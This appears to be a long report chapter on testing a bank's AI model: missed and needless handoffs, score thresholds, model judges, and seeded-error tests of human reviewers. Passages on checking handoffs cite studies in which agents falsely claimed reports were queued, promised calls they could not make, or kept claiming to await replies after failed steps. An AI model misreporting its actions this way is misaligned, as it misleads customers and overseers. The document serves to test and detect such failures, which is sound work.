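The test set also has to cover nights, holidays and full queues. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) compares warm transfers, in which the first agent introduces the customer to an expert, with cold ones, in which the agent passes her on without an introduction. Some of its rules allow a warm transfer only when an expert is free. At 3 a.m., the assistant may be right to make neither kind of transfer. If a customer's card is stolen, it could block the card, open a case, give her the number of a staffed emergency line and say truthfully when the fraud team will call. The experts should write down this expected result before the test.

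### Checking that a person receives the case

*SCOPE* (2026) strictly defines when a reply connects a customer with a person. The reply must transfer her to a live agent, open a ticket that a specialist will handle, tell her that a person will contact her, or link directly to a live chat with one. Giving a phone number, an email address or a general support page does not count. This definition is sensible for most cases, since a customer who receives a phone number has to start again, usually by waiting in another queue.

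The definition covers only the wording of the reply, however. An assistant that falsely promises a call would satisfy it. Several studies describe agents making claims of this kind:

- In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), agents in simulated bank departments faced a user designed to press them for commitments. One told a compliance officer that a report request was "queued", although no such queue existed.
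- *SimRPD* (2026) describes a recruitment agent that offered to arrange a phone call when the system had no way to do so.
- *VAmoS Bench* (2026) compares what voice agents tell callers with logs of the tools they used. Among the mismatches, fourteen involved a claim with no supporting tool evidence, four contradicted a tool's result, and nine described something too early or wrongly.

These examples show that false claims happen, but they are a poor guide to how often they would happen at a bank. The tester has to measure the rate by comparing each reply with the log and the receiving team's queue. Under the bank's test plan, a false assurance about a fraud report fails a hard gate. The opposite mistake also matters, because a customer who isn't told that the assistant has opened a case may report the theft again elsewhere or assume that nobody is acting.

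False claims have different causes and need different fixes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes claiming an action that does not appear in the log from claiming that a task is complete when the evidence shows otherwise. If the assistant announces a transfer without calling the transfer tool, its developers need to change its instructions or block the announcement until the tool confirms the transfer. If it calls the tool but ignores an error message, they need to change how it handles errors.

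Testers can provoke the second fault by making the transfer tool return an error, time out or send the case to a closed queue. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that needed information from one colleague in a simulated company but messaged another, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They also had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An assistant that keeps asking a customer to wait after a failed transfer would be making much the same mistake, although the tasks in the paper were not customer service.

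The last check involves the employee who receives the case. The tester records when she opens it, then asks her to state the customer's problem, the payment concerned and what the assistant has already promised, using only what is on her screen. If she has to ask the customer, the history has not arrived in usable form, even if the full chat is attached. This could happen when the chat runs to forty pages and has no summary.

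### Counting missed and needless handoffs

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 1,000 conversations, 100 of which need a person. The assistant hands over 70 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. The table compares the assistant with two applications that make no judgement.

| | The assistant | Never hands over | Always hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required handoffs made | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Missed handoffs | 30 (30%) | 100 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
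| Needless handoffs | 90 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (100%) |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 900 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% | 10% |

The assistant is less accurate than an application that never hands anyone to a person. Nine in ten conversations don't need a person, and accuracy counts every conversation equally, so the score mostly reflects whether the application avoids needless handoffs. The tester should separately report the share of conversations needing a person that the assistant failed to hand over and the share of the other conversations that it handed over needlessly.

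Results from You and colleagues show the same effect with real models. In one part of their study, 37 of 135 decision points in medical cases required more information before anyone could recommend care. The researchers tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for preset options. When "ask for information" was one of four possible actions and needed a probability of at least 50%, Jev flagged only one of the 37 and raised one false alarm. When the researchers asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged 36 but raised 54 false alarms among the other 98. Accuracy fell from 73% to 59%, although a model that never asked for information would also have scored 73%.

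Precision, the share of handoffs that were required, is useful for planning staff time but depends heavily on the mix of cases. For the bank's assistant, it is 70 out of 160, or 44%. Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall (the share of required handoffs made) above 90% for NatWest's handoff model. They measured both on a set of trigger phrases but do not say what share of the phrases called for a handoff. Suppose a model hands off 90% of the cases that require a person and 10% of those that don't. If half the test cases require a person, its precision is 90%. If one in ten does, the same model's precision is only 50%.

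The two errors also have different costs. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found that human raters made slightly more unnecessary referrals than AI models but missed far fewer necessary ones. It treats the human pattern as safer, because an extra referral creates work while a missed one can delay treatment. A bank can make this trade-off explicit by counting each needless handoff as 1 and each missed one as w:

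Cost = (missed handoffs × w) + needless handoffs

If a missed handoff is w times as bad as a needless one, the assistant's weighted error total is 30w + 90, compared with 100w for never handing over and 900 for always handing over. The assistant is therefore better than never handing over once w exceeds about 1.3, and always handing over is better than the assistant once w exceeds 27. A value above 27 is plausible for fraud, where a needless handoff takes a few minutes of an employee's time and a missed one may cost a customer her savings. For fraud reports, the bank might reasonably send every suspicious case to a person, provided the fraud team could handle the volume.

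A single weight for all missed handoffs is still too crude. Suppose 20 of the 100 required cases are fraud reports, weighted 50 each, and the other 80 are fee problems, weighted 3 each. One version of the assistant misses 2 fraud reports and 28 fee problems, and another misses 12 fraud reports and 18 fee problems. Both miss 30 cases and make 90 needless handoffs, so their accuracy is identical. With each needless handoff weighted 1, their weighted error totals are 274 and 744.

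The weights are judgements, so the bank should set them in advance, like its thresholds. They do not replace the hard gates, which even the better version fails because it missed two fraud reports.

### Handing over on a low score

Moving a score threshold trades missed handoffs against needless ones, but the same threshold can give very different results after a small change to the application.

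Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 topics. Yorke compared eight configurations of the model, which differed in such things as the examples in the prompt, the format of the answer and whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But when Yorke flagged for human review every output with a score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the configurations.

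The rule was useful in the default configuration, where it flagged 36.0% of outputs and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. Overall accuracy was similar in both configurations, so it did not reveal that the rule had almost stopped working.

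The extreme result may partly reflect how Yorke obtained the score. Yorke took the highest probability among the topic codes at one position in the output, and when reasoning came first, that position could come before the final answer. The study therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but a deployer could easily make the same measurement error. If a developer at the bank asked the assistant to reason before answering, referrals could unintentionally fall from 360 per 1,000 outputs to 9. The bank should repeat its tests after such a change and have an alarm for sudden shifts in the share of cases it refers.

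A deployer also needs to know how much review a threshold will require. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the application and its reviewers as one system, whose reliability R is:

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

Here c is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a is the system's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems that each answered 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each system stated its confidence as a percentage, and cases with confidence below a threshold went to review.

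Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, had almost equal accuracy without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For a deployer with 10,000 cases a month, that is a difference of 960 reviews a month. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases accepted without review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

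These percentages can be higher than the target requires, because a system that outputs only a few different confidence values allows only a few possible thresholds for sending cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

The results also assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. They calculate that reviewer accuracy could fall to about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4 before each system missed the target. A bank using this method would need to test its own reviewers before trusting the result.

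Thresholds tend to look better on the cases used to choose them than on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues chose theirs on half the cases and tested them on the other half. Across a range of targets, 95% of their policies passed when they aimed five percentage points above the target, compared with 46% when they aimed at the target itself. In a study by You and colleagues, thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at or below 10% produced 15 or 16 false alarms among 98 new decision points. The bank should keep some labelled conversations unseen until it has fixed the threshold.

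### What recent benchmarks have found

Few public benchmarks test a complete handoff, but several test parts of one. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. Its 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 planted blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information that an agent cannot resolve alone. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the planted blockers.

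On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within three attempts 90.7% of the time when it had all the information, but only 39.3% of the time when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Claude uncovered 61.2% of the blockers through its questions and GPT-5.4 only 22.7%, although 54.3% of each model's questions were relevant. On programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. Newer models may do better, and Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to get better at asking.

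The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that uncovers 80% of blockers scores only 14.5% if just 8% of its questions are relevant. Giving precision and recall equal weight is wrong for a bank's fraud cases, though perhaps about right for questions about opening hours. The more transferable finding is that most blockers became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, the share it uncovered fell from 61% to 11%. A handoff test that uses only opening messages would similarly miss cases in which the need for a person emerges later.

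The successors of τ-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents, are closer to the bank's situation. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) simulates a bank's customer support with 698 internal documents. The agent has to find the relevant policy, talk to a simulated customer and change the bank's database with tools, some of which it can discover only by reading the documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published success rate in July 2026 was around 25% on a single attempt. The best models reached only about 40% even with the necessary documents in the prompt.

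The simulation grades agents by the final state of the database, so an agent cannot pass by claiming to have done something it hasn't. But a correct database does not show that a person picked up a case, because the simulation has no service centre. The simulation's stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all of several attempts, is worth copying. If an assistant recognises a certain kind of fraud report 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it will recognise five such reports in a row only 59% of the time.

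Models appear better at recognising emergencies when the test asks them directly. In a study by You and colleagues, five models read 453 HealthBench conversations and chose between immediate emergency care, emergency care under certain conditions, and no emergency. Of the 134 conversations that physicians considered non-emergencies, each model sent between 0 and 6 to emergency care. The models recognised between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases. The low number of needless referrals is encouraging, but each model read a finished conversation and picked from three options. In a live chat about card fees, nobody prompts the assistant to consider whether the customer is in danger.

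Results are less reassuring in open conversation. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro talked to simulated users with varying levels of suicide risk. In 50 of 90 conversations, a model judge gave the chatbot the worst rating on guiding the user to human care, most often because the chatbot failed to offer mental healthcare resources, to encourage the user to seek support from a trusted person, or both. These were general-purpose chatbots without any route to a crisis team. By design, VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies, so a deployer with such a route would still have to test it separately.

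### Using a model as the judge

Experts cannot read thousands of simulated conversations, so testers often have a language model grade them. In the Singapore pilot run by the AI Verify Foundation, testers used model judges in 14 of the 17 use cases and human reviewers in 13, partly to calibrate the automated scores.

Testers should use logs, rather than a judge, to check anything the logs record, including whether the transfer tool ran and whether a case exists. A judge is useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a customer's remark amounted to a request for a person.

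Asking a judge narrow questions works better than asking for an overall grade. *SCOPE* separates whether a handoff was warranted, which requires reading the full conversation, from whether the final reply made one, which requires reading only that reply. Ordinary code then checks whether the two answers match. In VERA-MH, the judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious failures. Belli and colleagues found that this structure made both clinicians and models more consistent. It also shows which behaviour lowered the chatbot's rating.

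The instructions also have to define when a handoff is necessary. Depending on that definition, a judge can count the same transfer as a success or a failure, as *MM-tau-p²* (2026) illustrates. The bank should give its judge the same written policy that its experts used for labeling.

To check the judge, experts label a sample of conversations without seeing its verdicts. The tester first measures how well the experts agree with each other, because a judge cannot reliably match a standard that the experts do not share. Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 among their clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge and the clinicians' consensus. The higher score does not show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual differences. When the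 researchers treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

A judge model can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss the most serious errors. Four judge models matched clinicians' ratings on between 77% and 85% of the items that clinicians rated potentially very harmful. At that level of accuracy, a judge would fail to detect between four and seven of 30 missed handoffs. A judge model alone therefore cannot certify that an application passes a hard gate. People should read every conversation in which a missed handoff could cause severe harm, including those that the judge passed.

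Model judges are also better at some questions than others. At NatWest, the model judge agreed with experts 79% to 92% of the time on questions such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Because the ratings were yes-or-no, random answers would have agreed with the experts about half the time. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant notices frustrated customers should have people decide which customers were frustrated.

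Bentley and colleagues' judges gave very similar ratings when they graded the same conversations five times, with alphas of 0.92 or more, but this doesn't show that the ratings were correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Different judges can also share a mistake. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human label on 191 questions. Keeping only the questions on which they all agreed raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing a single answer. Discarding conversations on which several judges disagree would likewise make the assistant look better than it is, so testers should send those conversations to the experts.

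Bentley and colleagues also advise against relying on a single model to judge itself or others from its own family. The bank can use a judge from another supplier, adjust the judge's instructions on one set of labelled conversations and measure its agreement with the labels on a second set. The bank needs to repeat this measurement whenever the judge model changes, because a supplier's update could change the measured rate of missed handoffs even if the assistant stayed the same.

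## Testing whether human reviewers catch the application's mistakes

Human review exists for the cases where the application doesn't recognise that it should hand off to a person. At the bank, an employee checks every refund proposal above €50 before any money moves. The bank's records show how many proposals she refuses, but not how many wrong ones she approves, since nobody noticed those. To measure how many she misses, testers need outputs whose right answers they already know, including some that they have deliberately made wrong.

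### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The best-studied reason is automation bias, which the draft European standard on human oversight lists as something to test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. So the bank's reviewer might approve an €80 refund that the customer isn't owed, or approve a correct one without noticing that the bank charged the same fee twice. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained it as a problem of attention, because checking takes effort and people skip it most when they have a lot else to think about.

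Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The product was fictitious and made far more mistakes than a bank would tolerate, so these percentages are a poor guide to how refund reviewers would perform.

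Even without a machine's advice, people searching for a target miss a larger share as it becomes rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it among trained radiologists and US airport screeners. If 2% of the assistant's proposals are wrong, the reviewer sees 49 sound ones for every wrong one. A more accurate assistant makes errors rarer, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch.

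Time limits matter too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

P = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose errors in refund proposals take two minutes to find on average. A reviewer would find 22% of them in half a minute, 63% in two minutes and 92% in five. This is only a model, and time pressure may have a more complicated effect in practice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with AI help. They abandoned a correct initial judgement because of wrong advice in about 7% of 560 assessments, whether or not they were under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were. A tester who recorded only whether reviewers caught each mistake would miss that difference.

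Fluent writing may also make mistakes harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A bank could easily test it by planting the same wrong fee in a polished explanation and a clumsy one, then comparing how often reviewers catch it in each.

Reviewers also need something independent to check against. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then see an AI's answer with its cited sources, after which they could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that no citation supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought that one did.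 The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so this does not prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, a link chosen by the assistant is a weak check on its answer, so the bank's reviewer should be able to open the customer's transactions herself.

Finally, reviewers may leave mistakes uncorrected because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Bonuses for speed plausibly discourage corrections further, because refusing a refund takes longer than approving it.

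### Planting errors in normal work

Airports already use this method. Threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags, and tells a screener who spots one that it was a test. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require those who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

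The bank could test its refund reviewers as follows:

1. Choose errors that the assistant plausibly makes. Past complaints and overrides are the best source. Where there are too few, testers can adapt the types in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), whose researchers altered scientific manuscripts. They changed numbers to contradict a table, strengthened claims beyond the results, and reversed conclusions. The bank's equivalents might be an €86 refund for a €68 fee, "is entitled" where the rules say "may be", and a proposal that cites the right rule but applies it backwards. Testers should include omissions as well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, warns that these may be particularly hard to spot.
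2. Grade the errors by difficulty and confirm that somebody could find them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost all the AI reviewers caught more blatant errors than subtle ones, and people presumably do too, so a high score may only mean that the errors were easy. An expert should look for each error with the reviewer's screen and no time limit. If she can't find it, the bank needs to change the screen before it tests the reviewer.
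3. Set the rate at which the errors will appear. A low rate is more realistic, but it makes the test slower.
4. Build the block that protects customers before planting anything. Each seeded error should use a test customer's account and carry an identifier that the payment system recognises and the reviewer cannot see. The system then refuses to pay the proposal even if she approves it. Messages and calls to the "customer" should reach a tester.
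5. Mix the errors into the ordinary queue at random, on busy shifts as well as quiet ones. Testers should also plant sound proposals on test accounts. Otherwise, a reviewer who learned to recognise a test account would know that the proposal was wrong.
6. Record whether the reviewer noticed the error, what she did about it and how long she took. If she writes "amount looks odd" and approves the refund anyway, she has detected the error but not stopped it. Her reason matters as well, because refusing a wrong refund over an irrelevant detail is luck.
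7. After each shift, account for every seeded error and remove it from the queue, the refund statistics and the figures that determine bonuses. If one is missing, the test stops until somebody finds it.

The planted errors also have to look real, which airports have found difficult. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. The bank can run a similar check by asking a few employees who are not in the test to pick out the planted proposals from a mix of real and planted ones. If they can, the test partly measures how well reviewers spot fakes.

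### How seeding affects the reviewers

Planting errors can change the performance that testers are trying to measure. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of ordinary displays contained one. Adding displays that always contained a target, and telling the students so afterwards, helped them find more targets in the ordinary displays. In a version with two target letters and eye tracking, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

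The bank's reviewers will therefore probably do better during a test than after it ends. If testers plant 40 errors among 200 proposals, the planted error rate is 20%, ten times the rate assumed for the assistant. Planting 40 errors at the assumed rate of 2% would require 2,000 proposals, which might take a team a month. The quick test is still a sensible start, because reviewers who fail under such favourable conditions would probably fail under normal ones. If they pass, the bank can keep planting errors at a low rate permanently, so that any benefit from seeding becomes part of the control. This would slightly delay customers' refunds while reviewers deal with invented ones.

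The kind of planted error matters as much as the number. When all the extra displays in one experiment contained the same target letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing refund proposals, but a bank that planted only wrong amounts might similarly teach its reviewers to check the amount and ignore the name on the account.

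Reviewers should know that the bank plants errors, though not when or which ones. With secret testing, the bank would probably get a slightly more natural result once and then lose the reviewers' trust. Asking for consent is good practice but isn't enough, because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. The bank should therefore also consult staff representatives, agree who can see individual results and set a date for deleting them. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. Reviewers also deserve to see what they missed and to be warned if the planted cases include distressing material.

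Airports use individual scores to decide who needs retraining, and a bank could too. Disciplining reviewers for missed errors is risky, however, because their safest response would be to refuse anything slightly unusual, which would deny some customers refunds they are owed.

### Measuring skill and caution separately

A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error that testers had planted, so testers also have to count the sound outputs that reviewers reject. Reviewers do sometimes distrust an AI too much. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel examined 1,000 outputs associated with an AI's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

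Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones from her general willingness to object. It uses two results:

- The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she flags.
- The false alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that she flags.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong ones arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds her personal limit. Two formulas then describe her:

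d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. In most spreadsheets it is NORM.S.INV. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and sound outputs arouse, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, shows where the reviewer sets her limit. It is positive if she leans towards approving and negative if she leans towards refusing. (The earlier formula for uncorrected errors used c for the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which is H here.)

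Suppose that the bank's reviewer checks 200 outputs, of which 40 contain seeded errors and 160 are sound. Experts must have confirmed the 160, or she could get a false alarm for catching one of the assistant's own mistakes. She flags 24 of the errors and 16 of the sound outputs, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. That gives:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

c = −½(0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

A d′ of zero would mean that she could not tell wrong outputs from sound ones. With a d′ of 1.53, she would pick out the wrong output about 86% of the time if she saw one of each side by side. That is a useful level of skill, but her criterion of 0.51 means that she tends to accept outputs when unsure. She lets through 16 errors, some of which she may have found slightly suspicious. The table compares her with three other invented reviewers.

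| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 40 | Sound outputs refused, of 160 | d′ | c | Correct decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's reviewer | 24 | 16 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 168 |
| Stricter, with about the same skill | 31 | 36 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 155 |
| More skilled | 31 | 16 | 2.04 | 0.26 | 175 |
| Flags one in ten at random | 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 148 |

The bank could probably make its reviewer stricter by telling her to refuse whenever she is in doubt. She would then catch about seven more errors but also refuse about 20 more sound proposals. To catch those errors without the extra refusals, she would have to get better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, which might require more time, better information or training. As with handoffs, the number of correct decisions is a poor measure of her performance, because she would make 160 correct decisions by approving everything.

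A reviewer's skill at spotting mistakes and their readiness to reject work can change independently. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) tested AI models as overseers and gave them records of how a piece of work was done. With longer records, the models caught almost the same share of planted errors, but in one condition they wrongly rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. A tester who measured only the share of errors caught would have missed this increase.

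The example's figures are imprecise. A result of 24 out of 40 is compatible with a true hit rate of about 45% to 74%, and d′ could plausibly be between roughly 1.1 and 2.0. Pooling several reviewers' results can hide a reviewer who approves everything. The formulas don't give finite values when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total number of cases.

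As with needless handoffs, even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms when most cases are sound. Among 1,000 real proposals, of which 20 are wrong, the same reviewer would stop 12 wrong refunds and refuse 98 that customers were owed. She might well stop fewer than 12, because errors are rarer in real work than in the test. The bank might therefore want to have refusals checked again before telling customers.

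### What experiments on reviewers have found

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies, before most generative AI applications existed. Green argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The argument for testing reviewers with seeded errors is similar.

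*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, the closest match to approving refunds. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and average performance doesn't show how well reviewers prevent serious harm. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the few seriously harmful errors.

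Later trials with language models have been broadly consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two, from 2025 and 2026. In both, AI help improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This makes it more important for the bank to compare results with and without review.

Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice come closest to a seeded-error test. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on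 the three with errors was presumably larger. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, whereas a bank's reviewers have to read every proposal from the AI.

People's reported trust in AI is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. Because groups can differ this much, a deployer has good reason to test its own staff.

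Review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That task is easier than the bank reviewer's in one respect, because a doctor who was in the room remembers what the patient said, while the bank's reviewer has no memory of the customer's chat.

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong amount. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance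 on when to override the AI.

A seeded-error test would need a different design here, because a single discriminatory refusal may look reasonable. Testers could plant pairs of cases that differ only in the customer's sex or apparent origin, give them to different reviewers and compare the outcomes. The bank would still need systemic oversight to find patterns that no reviewer can see from her own queue.

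### What training, time and screen design can do

The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough. In the mammogram study, the AI's mistakes influenced experienced readers less, but the effect was large even among the most experienced. Training reviewers on the assistant's known faults may work better than general warnings about automation bias, though these studies did not compare the two.

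Changes to what reviewers see on screen have had mixed results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these additions together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light could also mislead physicians if the other models made the same error.

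Telling reviewers the application's accuracy rate carries a similar risk if that rate is wrong or out of date. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react less strongly, but an approval screen probably shouldn't show a supplier's optimistic benchmark score.

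Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. The format of the advice can matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when the model presented a list of possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave its standard output. A list may give physicians the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

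There is less direct evidence on workload limits. In Lijo's model, more time helps, but easier checking can help as much. If showing the fee and the proposed refund side by side halved the average time needed to find an error from two minutes to one, a reviewer with one minute per proposal would find 63% of errors instead of 39%. Extra time alone may help less than expected when errors are rare. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and that studies of having two people search have produced conflicting results.

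Reviewers who have too much to check might do better with a narrower job. Participants in grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases, rather than check every answer. Their preferences don't show which approach catches the most errors. The bank can test a narrower job by running the seeded-error test before and after the change, using new errors of similar difficulty, and seeing whether d′ rises or only c moves.

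### The objection that single outputs are the wrong thing to check

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, reports that financial regulators, including Bank of England executives, have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI. A Bank of England (2026) summary of industry roundtables also records the view that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, since approving an agent's actions has its own difficulties.

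Much of the evidence on wrong advice and discrimination supports them. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. For example, a bank could easily blame a reviewer for a wrong refund when the mistake was caused by a workload of 300 proposals a day.

But making one executive responsible for refunds doesn't stop a wrong payment. She still has to decide which controls to pay for, and she can't do that sensibly without knowing how many errors the reviewers catch. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a benchmarking study in which only one in five banks used tools to formally monitor how well human review of generative AI works. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered did so, using measures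 such as hit rates and error detection.

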